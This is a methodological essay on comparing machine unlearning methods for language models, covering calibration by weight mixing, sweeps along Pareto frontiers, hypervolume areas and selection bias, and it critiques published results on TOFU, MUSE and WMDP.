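*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on mixing unlearned models, reports that one unlearning run on Llama-3.2-1B took 10 to 20 minutes, while checking extraction strength took about three seconds.

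### Results on TOFU

The next table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B with the 10% forget set and τ = 0.90. "KL" is gradient ascent with a drift penalty. Wang and colleagues give no uncalibrated scores for GradDiff or for training the model to answer "I don't know".

| Method | Retain set, uncalibrated | Forget set, uncalibrated | Retain set, calibrated | Forget set, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
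| Original model | 0.828 | 0.831 | – | – |
| GradDiff | – | – | 0.777 | **0.098** |
| KL | 0.269 | 0.031 | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.694 | 0.162 | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| "I don't know" training | – | – | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 0.753 |

Before calibration, gradient ascent forgets more than NPO but retains less, so neither method dominates. After calibration, NPO still retains more and also has less of the forget set left (0.370, against 0.492 for gradient ascent). Gradient ascent had looked better at forgetting only because it had destroyed the model's knowledge indiscriminately.

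GradDiff leads by a wide margin here, but other methods do better in other settings. Each cell below shows the method with the lowest calibrated score on the forget set.

| Model | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | NPO (0.126) | Gradient ascent (0.296) | Gradient ascent (0.249) |
| Llama-2-7B | GradDiff (0.029) | KL (0.095) | GradDiff (0.098) |

Wang and colleagues doubt the two wins for gradient ascent because the model still had the knowledge when they tested it on paraphrased versions of the data. With the 5% forget set, gradient ascent's calibrated score on the paraphrases was 0.235, compared with 0.237 for the original model and 0.005 for GradDiff. Paraphrasing also removes most of GradDiff's lead on Llama-2-7B with the 10% forget set, where GradDiff, KL and NPO all score between 0.120 and 0.124.

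GradDiff's calibrated score also depends heavily on λ. It is 0.098 at λ = 2, but 0.293 at λ = 1 and 0.318 at λ = 4, and either of those would put GradDiff slightly behind KL. The low score may be real, but the experiment needs repeating with other random seeds before anyone relies on it.

### Equal utility is only approximate

The calibrated retain scores in the main table range from 0.70 to 0.79. This spread doesn't affect GradDiff's win over KL, NPO or gradient ascent, since GradDiff's retain score is at least as high as theirs. RMU's retain score is 0.01 higher than GradDiff's, which is trivial compared with the difference of 0.65 between them on the forget set.

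The mismatch matters more in the main comparison. With τ = 0.90, no calibrated Llama-2-7B model should score below 0.745 on the retain set, but 7 of the 18 do, including KL's winning model for the 5% forget set, at 0.721. This may be because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, even if that α failed the test.

The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' recommendation to use temperature scaling, which softens the model's predictions while it forgets. With the 10% forget set on Llama-2-7B, this lowered KL's remaining extraction strength from 0.279 to 0.073. But the retain score also fell, from 0.777 to 0.685, so some of the apparent gain probably comes from lost utility.

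A finer search would help. When Yang, Wang and colleagues mixed models with a similar search, their main measure of error, the distance from perfect forgetting and retention, fell from 46.3 after two halvings to 25.2 after four. Someone running a calibrated comparison should keep the last α that passed and publish the utility actually reached next to each forgetting score.

### The ranking can change with τ

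Wang and colleagues write that changing τ leaves the ranking by extraction strength unchanged. Their results for Phi-1.5 roughly support this, but those for Llama-2-7B don't. The table shows how much remains of the 5% forget set, with retain scores in brackets.

| Method | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.000 (0.32) | 0.000 (0.47) | 0.094 (0.72) |
| GradDiff | 0.000 (0.33) | 0.003 (0.48) | 0.330 (0.75) |
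| Gradient ascent | 0.122 (0.35) | 0.158 (0.47) | 0.701 (0.76) |
| NPO | 0.189 (0.54) | 0.281 (0.64) | 0.116 (0.72) |
| RMU | 0.207 (0.32) | 0.332 (0.49) | 0.400 (0.71) |
| "I don't know" training | 0.212 (0.31) | 0.368 (0.48) | 0.549 (0.77) |

Gradient ascent ranks third at the two looser levels and last at the strictest. If mixing the gradient ascent model with the original restored retain-set and forget-set knowledge in proportion, a mix that scored 0.47 on the retain set would score about 0.44 on the forget set. The actual mix scored 0.158, so it had forgotten selectively. At a retain score of 0.76, the proportional forget score would be 0.71 and the measured score was 0.70, so almost all of the selectivity was gone.

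NPO's results are harder to explain. Less of the forget set remains at a retain score of 0.72 than at 0.64, which shouldn't happen if all three models are mixes from the same run. The runs may have used different settings.

NPO also has much higher utility than the other methods at the two looser levels. Calibration can raise a model's utility but can't lower it, because α can't exceed 1. A model that already exceeds the required level stays unchanged, and its extra utility doesn't count in the comparison, as with a utility floor. Calibration therefore equalises utility only if τ is high enough that every model needs some mixing.

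In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure at three levels to test GRU, which removes the part of each forgetting update that would harm retention. They measured utility with TOFU's model utility and forgetting with the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality, so calibration doesn't require extraction strength. These are the forgetting results for Phi-1.5 with the 5% forget set. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better, and the original model scores −28.8.

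| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent + GRU | NPO | NPO + GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU improves forgetting in all six comparisons here and in all six with the 10% forget set. The models in each comparison have the same utility to two decimal places, so this is strong evidence that GRU helps these two methods on this model.

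The best method still depends on the utility level τ. With GRU added, gradient ascent forgets slightly more than NPO at 85%, but NPO forgets more at 90% and 95%. A comparison at a single τ covers only one point on the frontier.

None of these models has forgotten enough to pass the statistical test. The test scores appear to be natural logarithms, which would put the usual threshold of 0.05 at −3.0. NPO with GRU passed before calibration, with a score of −0.9 and a utility of 0.39. Raising its utility to 0.44, which is 85% of the original's, lowered the score to −9.5. Gradient ascent without GRU, calibrated to 95%, is barely distinguishable from the original model. Calibrated results can therefore rank methods correctly even if none works well enough to use at that level of utility.

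### The mixed model is a different model

A calibrated comparison ranks each unlearning method in combination with mixing. This is the right comparison if the developer plans to release the mixed model, and Wang and colleagues suggest mixing as a practical way to protect utility. If the developer plans to release the unlearned model as it is, the ranking applies to mixed models that nobody will use.

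Mixing doesn't make up for a badly chosen run either. RMU scored zero on both sets before calibration, so its 0.753 comes from mixing a broken model with the original. On WMDP, with different settings, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point. Training length matters too. With the 5% forget set on Llama-2-7B, KL trained for the standard five epochs had calibrated scores of 0.721 on the retain set and 0.095 on the forget set. After only two epochs, both scores were better, at 0.793 and 0.023. Each method still needs a proper search over its settings, although calibration makes the search easier to judge because it leaves mainly one number to compare.

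The best tradeoffs also may not lie on the straight line between the original model's weights and an unlearned model's. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that mixing the original model with two unlearned ones often gave better models, even when the two unlearning runs differed only in their random seed. They first find the best mix of the original and the better unlearned model, then mix the result with the other unlearned model.

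With GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B, this raised their combined score for forgetting and retention from 5.64 to 7.78 and took about 70% less computing time than seven tuning runs. They compare it with the best tuned run, not with the best point on a single line, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the second unlearned model. A method that looks weak on its own line might still do better on another route.

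Mixing could also bring back forgotten knowledge in ways that ordinary tests miss. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested their mixed models with jailbreak prompts, questions in other languages and retraining on the forgotten data. Overall, the mixed models were about as robust as tuned ones, though resistance to retraining improved in some cases and weakened in others.

Some methods can't take part at all. EASE, for example, leaves the model's weights alone, so there is nothing to mix.

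### Objections to relying on extraction strength

Dorna and colleagues object that nobody has shown that extraction strength covers every aspect of forgetting. They add that the comparison has no privacy measure to detect over-forgetting and no check on the fluency of answers about the forget set. These objections concern what Wang and colleagues measured, and someone could add the missing tests without changing the mixing procedure.

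They do partly support the choice of metric, since extraction strength also ranked first in their test of 12 metrics. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they checked how well each metric distinguished models that had learned the facts from models that had not.

The later mixing experiments support the fluency objection well. After the triangle search on Llama-3.2-3B, GradDiff had a higher combined score for forgetting and retention than NPO (7.78 against 7.29), so a comparison on that score alone would favour GradDiff. But when Yang, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of answers to forget-set questions, GradDiff scored 2.15, compared with 5.35 for NPO and 6.25 for the original model.

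Extraction strength is also a narrow measure of utility. Wang and colleagues calculate it on 400 TOFU questions kept out of unlearning, so it measures how well the model can still recite answers about fictitious authors. Two models with equal scores could differ widely on MMLU or in ordinary conversation. As with a utility floor, a test of the model's intended job would be more useful, provided the score changes smoothly enough for the search to work.

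### Matching forgetting instead of utility

Evaluators can also equalise forgetting and then compare utility. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) describes a protocol that first tunes the methods until their forgetting scores match as closely as possible, trying weights on the retention objective between 0.1 and the default of 1.0 where necessary.

This approach suits hazardous knowledge, where a developer may require a fixed amount of forgetting and want to keep as much utility as possible. It also compares models that the methods produced directly. However, it depends on retuning, so a method whose results jump between settings may never match the others closely. Mixing could also work here, with α chosen to reach a set forgetting score, as long as the unlearned model has forgotten at least that much.

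## Tracing and comparing full Pareto frontiers

A utility floor or a calibrated comparison tests methods at one level of utility, and a different method may win at another level. In a full sweep, the experimenter runs each method at many settings, from one that barely changes the model to one that forgets as much as required, and compares the utility each method keeps at every level of forgetting.

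### Running the sweep

The procedure that Shkabrii and colleagues followed is a good template:

1. Use the same model, data, optimiser, batch size and training length for every method.
2. For each method, choose hyperparameters that control how strongly it forgets, usually the learning rate and a weight in the training loss. Start from published values.
3. Extend the ranges in both directions until the gentlest run barely changes the model and the harshest one reaches the forgetting target.
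4. Add values in between wherever a small change in a hyperparameter has a large effect.
5. Remove each method's dominated points.
6. Plot the remaining points, with the original model and the target marked.

The third and fourth steps need repeating for every model, because a range that suits one can miss most of the frontier on another. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, ran GradDiff with three weights on the 10% TOFU forget set. They write its loss as

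c × retain loss − (1 − c) × forget loss,

so c = 1 is ordinary training on the retain set, c = 0 is gradient ascent and c = 0.5 is standard GradDiff. Each cell below gives the word overlap with the correct answers, first on the forget set (lower is better) and then on the retain set (higher is better). The original models score about 1.00 on both. The last row is their own method, NGDiff, which adjusts the weight during training.

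| Method | Phi-1.5 | GPT2-XL | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, c = 0.9 | 0.805 / 0.992 | 0.029 / 0.381 | 1.000 / 0.999 |
| GradDiff, c = 0.5 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.945 / 0.944 |
| GradDiff, c = 0.1 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.410 / 0.517 |
| NGDiff | 0.024 / 0.747 | 0.046 / 0.792 | 0.009 / 0.996 |

On GPT2-XL, even the weight that gives the weakest unlearning removes 62% of the utility, so the sweep needs values of c above 0.9. On Mistral-7B, the run with the strongest unlearning still leaves 0.41 on the forget set, so the sweep needs a smaller c or a higher learning rate. The three weights reach both ends of the trade-off on Phi-1.5, but none gives a result between 0.805 and 0.027, where the most useful models probably are.

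Some gaps in a frontier span only a narrow range of hyperparameter values. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove a Phi-3 model's knowledge of ten famous people. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the model still knew much of the material. At 7 × 10⁻⁸, its accuracy fell to 2.3% on questions about those people, but it was only 2.0% on related questions that the model should still have answered. Any usable model lies between these two learning rates, which differ by a factor of just over two.

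### What a weighted loss can trace

Sweeping c is a natural way to trace a frontier. Jin and colleagues restate a known result that, for any c strictly between 0 and 1, the model with the lowest weighted loss is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model dominates it. If another model had a lower retain loss and at least as high a forget loss, its weighted loss would be lower, so the first model couldn't have been the minimum. The same argument works if the other model has a higher forget loss and no higher retain loss.

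They extend this to methods that change the weight during training, as long as the weight converges to a fixed value. Their own method, NGDiff, divides the gradient of each loss by its length before subtracting one from the other, so that neither task dominates. They prove that, unless the two gradients are parallel, a small enough step in the resulting direction both lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss.

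These results apply less to real unlearning runs than they seem to. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem applies only to the global minimum, which training may not reach. That minimum may not even exist, because the forget loss has no upper limit. The proof for changing weights also treats a point where training settles as the minimum, which is valid for convex problems but not for neural networks in general.

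The theorems are also about training losses, but the plotted frontiers show test scores. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff dominates GradDiff at c = 0.5 on both scores in the table. That couldn't happen if GradDiff had reached its minimum and the scores had followed the losses, so at least one of those conditions failed.

Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees only that every minimum of the weighted loss is on the frontier. Some frontier points aren't the minimum for any weight. Here is an invented example with three possible models. The retain loss should be low and the forget loss high, and bold marks the lowest weighted loss in each column.

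| Model | Retain loss | Forget loss | Weighted loss, c = 0.70 | Weighted loss, c = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.160 | **−0.136** |
| Middle | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.040 | 0.016 |
| Harsh | 1.0 | 3.0 | **−0.200** | −0.120 |

None of the three models dominates another, so all are on the frontier. But the middle model beats the gentle one only if the weight c is below 0.625, and it beats the harsh one only if c is above 0.833. No weight meets both conditions, so the sweep never selects the middle model. It switches from the gentle model to the harsh one at about c = 0.714, however closely the experimenter spaces the weights.

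No value of c selects the middle model because it lies in a dent, or concave stretch, of the frontier. A straight line from the gentle model to the harsh one passes through a retain loss of 0.6 at a forget loss of 2.0, but the middle model's retain loss there is 0.8. Models with the same weighted loss all lie on a straight line, and minimising that loss moves the line outwards until it touches only the outermost point, which is never in a dent. If the middle model's retain loss were 0.5, the frontier would bulge outwards there and any c between about 0.67 and 0.77 would select it.

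This is a good reason to vary more than the loss weight. Real runs usually stop before they reach a minimum, so a different learning rate or training length can produce a model inside the dent. Training with a limit on the retain loss instead of a weight can also produce one. If a sweep keeps jumping over the same gap as the weights get closer together, a second hyperparameter is worth trying, whether the cause is a dent or unstable training.

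### Seven methods on eight benchmarks

In the PINT study, Shkabrii and colleagues ran a thorough sweep. They compared PINT with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU on eight benchmarks: three sizes of TOFU forget set, both halves of MUSE, the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and a test called Gaussian poisons.

The poisons are random noise that other researchers added to some of a model's training sequences. The noise is unrelated to the text, so researchers can use a statistical test to look for traces of it in the model's gradients. A model that was never trained on the noise should show no trace, which gives unlearning methods a target without the need to retrain a model for comparison.

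The search used roughly 2,000 H100 GPU-hours for about 2,400 settings, an average of 50 minutes per setting. Testing can take up much of that time. With the 10% TOFU forget set, PINT takes 30 seconds to train and more than four minutes to evaluate. On the poisons, a PINT run trains for about 20 minutes, but its eight tests, one every 25 steps, take about 84 minutes in total. With the larger MUSE models, by contrast, NPO takes two hours to train on the Harry Potter books and three minutes to evaluate.

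The most informative result is on the MUSE news articles. When forgetting is measured by questions about the articles to be forgotten, every method loses at least a third of the original model's utility before it forgets as much as the retrained model. A table with one row per method couldn't have established this, because a poor result might only reflect badly chosen settings. The wide search over settings makes that explanation much less likely.

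The same runs do far better when the test is whether the model can continue a passage word for word. On this test, PINT matches the retrained model's forgetting and keeps 91% of the original model's utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. All the methods trained on the raw text of the articles, which may be why they suppress recitation more easily than knowledge of the facts. A publisher worried about copying would care more about this frontier than the first, which measures whether the model still knows the facts.

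The figure for gradient ascent is striking because the original MUSE paper reported only one result for it, with a utility of 0.0 on these articles. The learning rate is gradient ascent's only hyperparameter, so sweeping it was enough to find a model that no longer recited the articles and was still useful.

On the poisons, PINT kept 91% of the original model's utility while making the noise undetectable, compared with 63% for the best other method. PINT also had the best average area under the frontier across the benchmarks. Since PINT is the researchers' own method, their wide search over the other methods' settings makes these results more convincing than a comparison with default settings would be.

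The search also strengthened the earlier finding that RMU removed fictitious people's majors along with their occupations, because this still happened after Shkabrii and colleagues had tuned RMU over layers and hyperparameters.

### Reading the curves

On a plot with forgetting on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, a higher curve means more utility for the same amount of forgetting. If one method's curve is above another's at every level of forgetting tested, that method is better regardless of how forgetting is weighted against utility. This holds only for the two measures plotted and the settings searched.

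When two methods' frontiers cross, each method is better for some users, so it is useful to report where they cross. If they cross at a forgetting score of 0.8, someone who needs 0.9 should choose the method with higher utility above 0.8, even if the other has higher utility over most of the plot.

Plotting software usually joins the points on a frontier with straight lines, which can be misleading where there are gaps. On the joint frontier of invented methods A and B, a line from B1 at (0.75, 0.96) to A2 at (0.85, 0.85) suggests a utility of about 0.90 at a forgetting score of 0.80, but nobody has made a model with those scores. The best available model with a forgetting score of at least 0.80 is A2, whose utility is 0.85. Drawing the frontier as steps shows this correctly. Mixing the weights of B1 and A2 might fill the gap with little compute, but the mixed model would still need testing.

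A curve can also stop short of the target. Sometimes the experimenter didn't try harsh enough settings. But if the harshest runs have already ruined the model without reaching the target, trying even harsher ones is unlikely to help. In either case, the accurate entry for that method at the target is "not reached", rather than a value read from an extension of the curve.

It helps to read what the models write at different settings. With the 10% TOFU forget set, a moderate setting of PINT often replaced the forgotten facts with fluent wrong answers, much as the retrained model did, although some answers were gibberish. At a stronger setting, it mostly returned nothing. On a plot that treats less overlap with the correct answer as better, these empty answers look like an improvement.

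The dominated points are also worth showing, in a paler colour, because they indicate how hard the frontier is to reach. If a method has an excellent frontier but hundreds of useless settings far below it, someone who can do only five runs will have difficulty reaching that frontier.

#### The same sweep with three measures of utility

Singh and colleagues ran a smaller sweep to test their method, JensUn. It trains a model to answer "No idea" to the targeted questions while keeping its other predictions close to the original model's. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 100 facts about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question.

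One comparison varied the weight on the retain loss and plotted forgetting against three measures of utility. JensUn was on the frontier in all three plots, which is a weaker result than having the highest curve. The main results, which use one chosen setting per method, show the difference. KL-Div is similar to JensUn but uses a different measure of the distance between predictions, and DPO is preference-based.

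| Method | Accuracy on forgotten facts (lower is better) | Win rate against the original | Variety of wording | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.0% | 0.48 | 625 | 57.7% |
| KL-Div | 1.0% | 0.36 | 600 | 58.1% |
| RMU | 12.0% | 0.37 | 618 | 49.6% |
| DPO | 32.0% | 0.42 | 628 | 58.5% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a language model judge preferred the unlearned model's answer to the original's, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no loss. By this measure, JensUn dominates the other three methods. When utility is measured by variety of wording, which falls when a model repeats itself, DPO is also on the frontier. On MMLU, DPO and KL-Div are both on the frontier with JensUn, because each keeps slightly more utility than JensUn but forgets less.

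The MMLU differences are small enough to be chance, since Singh and colleagues used 5,000 questions and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. MMLU is also a poor guide to whether a model can hold a conversation. For a chatbot, the win rate is the more relevant axis, and JensUn's lead on it is large. The win rates in the sweep are less precise because they come from 100 prompts, with a standard error of up to 0.05.

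A sweep over one weight takes much less compute than the PINT search. The main experiments on this dataset, including all the tuning, took 70 to 90 A100 GPU hours. However, an earlier search had largely settled the learning rate, and a different combination of learning rate and weight might give some of the methods a higher curve.

Two models at almost the same point can also differ in ways that neither axis measures. After 200 training steps, JensUn had a forget accuracy of 0% and a win rate of 0.48, and after 400 steps it had 1% and 0.53. Singh and colleagues then trained both models further on the retain set, which contains related facts. The 200-step model recovered 23% of the forgotten facts and the 400-step model recovered 3%.

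### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

Going from A1 to A2 in the invented example raises the forgetting score by 0.25 and lowers utility by only 0.10. That may be a good trade, but it doesn't shift method A's frontier, because A2 was already available at a harsher setting. A shift would make new combinations possible, such as more forgetting at the same utility.

Papers often claim to have shifted a frontier, which is hard to check from one point per method. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, argue that choosing better data can shift the frontier. A developer may notice an unwanted output without knowing which training examples caused it. Their method, RASLIK, compares the compressed gradients of examples with that of the unwanted output. It puts examples whose gradients point in the same direction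 into the forget set and those whose gradients point in the opposite direction into the retain set.

They call a choice of data "Pareto-improving" if it allows stronger forgetting "without disproportionate loss of retention", or better retention without undermining forgetting. The first condition is looser than dominance. The move from A1 to A2 would arguably satisfy it, so a method could pass just by forgetting more aggressively.

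The main results for RASLIK cover eight combinations of model, dataset and unlearning algorithm, with one point for each way of choosing the data. The toughest comparison is with "oracle" sampling, which draws the forget set from examples already labelled as targets. RASLIK dominates oracle sampling in one of the eight combinations. In the other seven, one method forgets more and the other retains more. With the OLMo-2 model and GradDiff on the first dataset, for example, RASLIK scored 0.272 on the forget set and 0.555 on the retain set, while oracle sampling scored 0.239 and 0.418. RASLIK retained much more but forgot less, and a gentler unlearning run on the oracle's data might have reached the same scores.

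RASLIK is on the frontier in all eight combinations, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence for the method. But random data selection is also on the frontier in five of them. It often leads to weak forgetting and high retention, and a point at either extreme is hard to dominate.

They also rank the methods by distance from perfect forgetting and retention, and RASLIK does well on this. But the distance is a composite score that builds in a particular trade-off between forgetting and retention. It also depends on how the results of all the methods vary together, so adding or removing one method can change the distances of the others.

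A second experiment with Pythia-2.8B suggests that comparisons of single points can be fragile. In the main results for GradDiff on the first dataset, the model forgot more and retained less with RASLIK than with oracle sampling. Both differences reversed in the later experiment, which used the same model, dataset and algorithm.

| Choice of data | Main results: forget / retain | Later experiment: forget / retain |
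|---|---|---|
| Oracle sampling | 0.103 / 0.207 | 0.084 / 0.147 |
| RASLIK | 0.084 / 0.166 | 0.089 / 0.174 |

The two methods swapped places along the tradeoff between the two experiments, either because the random seed differed or because the settings changed. Neither method dominated the other in either experiment.

RASLIK may well shift the frontier, but showing this would require keeping the unlearning algorithm fixed, running each choice of data at a range of learning rates or loss weights, and comparing the resulting curves. Jin and colleagues come closer to this for NGDiff on Phi-1.5. They plot its result against a sweep of GradDiff weights, and it lies outside the curve. That is better evidence than a comparison of two points, although NGDiff also had an automatic learning rate. Without it, NGDiff's retain score fell from 0.75 to 0.61, still twice GradDiff's at c = 0.5.

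### Unequal search and lucky runs

Adding runs can never make a frontier worse, because a frontier keeps only the runs that no other run dominates. A method with more runs therefore has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

Methods with different numbers of hyperparameters are difficult to search equally. In the PINT study, gradient ascent has one hyperparameter to tune, PINT has two and SimNPO has up to five. A grid with three values of each would need 3 runs for gradient ascent, 9 for PINT and up to 243 for SimNPO. If every method gets the same number of runs, most of SimNPO's settings may go untested. Running the full grid for each method avoids this, but SimNPO then has far more chances to score well by luck.

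On the poisons, Shkabrii and colleagues gave each method nine runs, but computing time still differed because an NPO run trains for 23 minutes and a gradient ascent run for 8. On the other benchmarks, they extended each method's ranges as needed, which is better for finding its true limits but doesn't equalise the number of runs. To check the effect, one could pick, say, 20 of each method's runs at random, draw the frontiers from those, and repeat this many times. If the ranking holds in nearly all the repeats, unequal search probably doesn't explain it.

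Luck biases results upward even when the search is equal across methods. The winner of any search tends to have had an error in its favour, as with the checkpoints selected in *Open-MMUnlearning*. On a frontier, this happens at every level of forgetting, because runs with unlucky errors tend to be dominated and drop out.

All the runs behind each PINT frontier share one random seed, so they don't show how much a result would change with another seed. For example, when Shkabrii and colleagues varied the number of answers that PINT processes together, the alternatives kept 0.005 to 0.031 less utility at the retrained model's level of forgetting on the two larger TOFU sets. The larger difference may be real, but the smaller one could easily be noise.

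#### Intervals around each point

The least that a frontier plot should show is how precisely each point was measured. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, do this with a paired bootstrap, in a study of unlearning for AI agents that have a memory and can search the web. The method works as follows:

1. For each question, calculate how much the score changed between the original and unlearned models.
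2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these changes, allowing repeats, and take its mean.
3. Do this 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so comparing the models question by question removes that variation. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B without memory or search, on 200 forget-set questions and 3,800 retain-set questions from TOFU. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, in percentage points.

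| Method | Change on forget set (95% interval) | Change on retain set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | −2.0 (−3.4 to −0.5) | +0.3 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| GradDiff | −6.3 (−7.8 to −4.7) | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) |
| NPO | −22.9 (−25.2 to −20.6) | −15.8 (−16.3 to −15.2) |

None of the methods dominates another. The intervals don't overlap on either measure, so the order of these three models is unlikely to depend on which questions were in the test. The forget set has far fewer questions than the retain set, so its intervals are more than four times as wide. On a plot, each point would have a much longer error bar for forgetting than for utility.

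The intervals for the forget set are probably a little too narrow, because its 200 questions cover ten authors, 20 each, and a model that has forgotten one fact about an author may be more likely to have forgotten the others. Drawing whole authors instead of separate questions would account for this.

The intervals also describe only these particular models, because Lin and colleagues test one checkpoint per method. They don't include the effect of another training seed or setting. Bootstrapping the best result of a large search wouldn't remove the selection bias either, because the interval would be built around a score that is already too high.

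#### Testing the frontier again

The direct remedy is to retrain the points on or near each frontier with new seeds after the search. Averaging only the new runs, without the original result that got each point selected, gives a fairer curve. Some points will probably drop below others that they used to dominate.

Retraining five points per method with three new seeds, for seven methods on eight benchmarks, would take 840 runs. At the PINT study's average of 50 minutes per run, that is 700 GPU-hours, about a third of what the original search used.

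Evaluators who can't afford to retrain the selected models with new seeds can at least test them on new questions. They can use half of the utility questions to choose the frontier and the other half to report it. The forget set is harder to divide because the model is supposed to forget all of it, but they can test on new rewordings of its questions instead. If there is money for only one, new seeds are better than new questions, which correct for luck in the test but not in training.

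If the model will be part of a larger system, the second test should use that system. Lin and colleagues compared GradDiff and NPO versions of Qwen3-8B. When the models were tested alone, GradDiff dominated NPO, scoring 20.9 on the forget set and 32.0 on the retain set, against 21.9 and 24.7. With memory and web search added, GradDiff scored 14.5 and 45.3, and NPO scored 18.3 and 52.8. GradDiff still revealed less, but NPO now kept more, so neither dominated the other.

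## Summarising a frontier by the area beneath it

Tracing full frontiers produces many curves. The PINT study compares seven methods on eight benchmarks, which gives 56 frontiers, and few readers will look at them all. Researchers therefore still want one number per frontier, usually the area under it.

The measure comes from optimisation research. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, used it to compare algorithms that search for a range of good compromises, and called it the "size of the space covered". It is now usually called the hypervolume, because the same definition works with three or more measures.

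### Calculating the area

To compute the area beneath a frontier, we take the highest utility the method reached at each level of forgetting or beyond, then add these up across all levels. We include points beyond each level because a model that forgets more than required still meets the requirement. On a plot, each operating point covers a rectangle from the origin to the point, and the area is everything these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once.

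Here is the calculation for invented methods A and B.

| Method | Levels of forgetting | Best utility | Width × height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.60 | 0.95 (A1) | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.5700 |
| A | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.85 (A2) | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| A | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.50 (A3) | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0500 |
| **A, total** | | | **0.8325** |
| B | 0 to 0.75 | 0.96 (B1) | 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.7200 |
| B | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.80 (B2) | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0400 |
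| B | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.60 (B3) | 0.17 × 0.60 = 0.1020 |
| **B, total** | | | **0.8620** |

B's area is larger by 0.0295. If a method has only one operating point, its area is F × U, so the area extends the product score from a single model to a whole frontier.

The area's main advantage is that it is consistent with dominance. A new point that no existing point dominates or equals extends the region beneath the frontier, so the area rises. Adding A2 to B's three points raises B's area from 0.862 to 0.877, while adding A1 changes nothing because B1 dominates it. So a method whose frontier dominates another's always has the larger area. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020), only measures based on the hypervolume guarantee this. A larger area doesn't imply dominance, however, since B has the larger area but A2 dominates B2.

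Zitzler and Thiele point out another advantage, which is that each method's score doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

### The reference point

The area was measured from the origin, but it could have been measured from another corner. This corner is called the reference point, and moving it can change which method ranks first.

Suppose nobody would deploy a model with a forgetting score below 0.75 or a utility below 0.70, so only the region above those limits counts. A1 then forgets too little, and A3 and B3 have too little utility. B1 sits exactly on the limit for forgetting, so its rectangle has no width. That leaves one point each:

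- A2 covers (0.85 − 0.75) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.015.
- B2 covers (0.80 − 0.75) × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.005.

Now A wins, with three times B's area. This is a little unfair to B1, which meets both requirements and has the highest utility of all six models. Lowering the limit on forgetting to 0.65 gives B1 some width, and B wins again, by 0.031 to 0.030.

*Dominance Move* (2017) has a similar example with two measures where lower is better. The first set of points has a larger area than the second (44 to 40) when the reference point is (11, 9), but a smaller area (48 to 49) when it is (10, 11).

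*Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) advises choosing a reference point that every point on the true frontier dominates, so that the true frontier gets the largest possible area. The origin generally works when both scores run from 0 to 1, but perplexity has no upper limit and so gives no natural reference point. In the whole-answer results of Khan and colleagues, GraphSU leaks 46.83% at a perplexity of 3.27, and GRU leaks 38.13% at a perplexity of 79.11. If the area is measured from 100% leakage and a perplexity of 10, GRU's point covers no area. Raising the reference perplexity to 1,000 follows the advice, but GRU's point then covers more area than GraphSU's (about 570 against 530), even though GRU's model is badly damaged, because the difference between 3.27 and 79.11 is small on that scale.

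Some scaling choices, such as multiplying every utility score by a constant, don't change the ranking of methods because they multiply every area by the same constant. But correcting for chance moves the reference point, and capping scores can erase differences between them, so both can change the ranking.

### PINT's areas

Shkabrii and colleagues rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target scores 1. They measure utility as a share of the original model's, and for WMDP they count only performance above chance. They cap both scores at 1. A method that reaches the target without losing any utility gets an area of 1, and one that forgets nothing gets 0. Because of the cap, forgetting more than the target does not change the area.

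PINT's area averages 0.95, while no other method averages more than 0.90. Its area is the largest, or within 1% of the largest, on six of the eight benchmarks.

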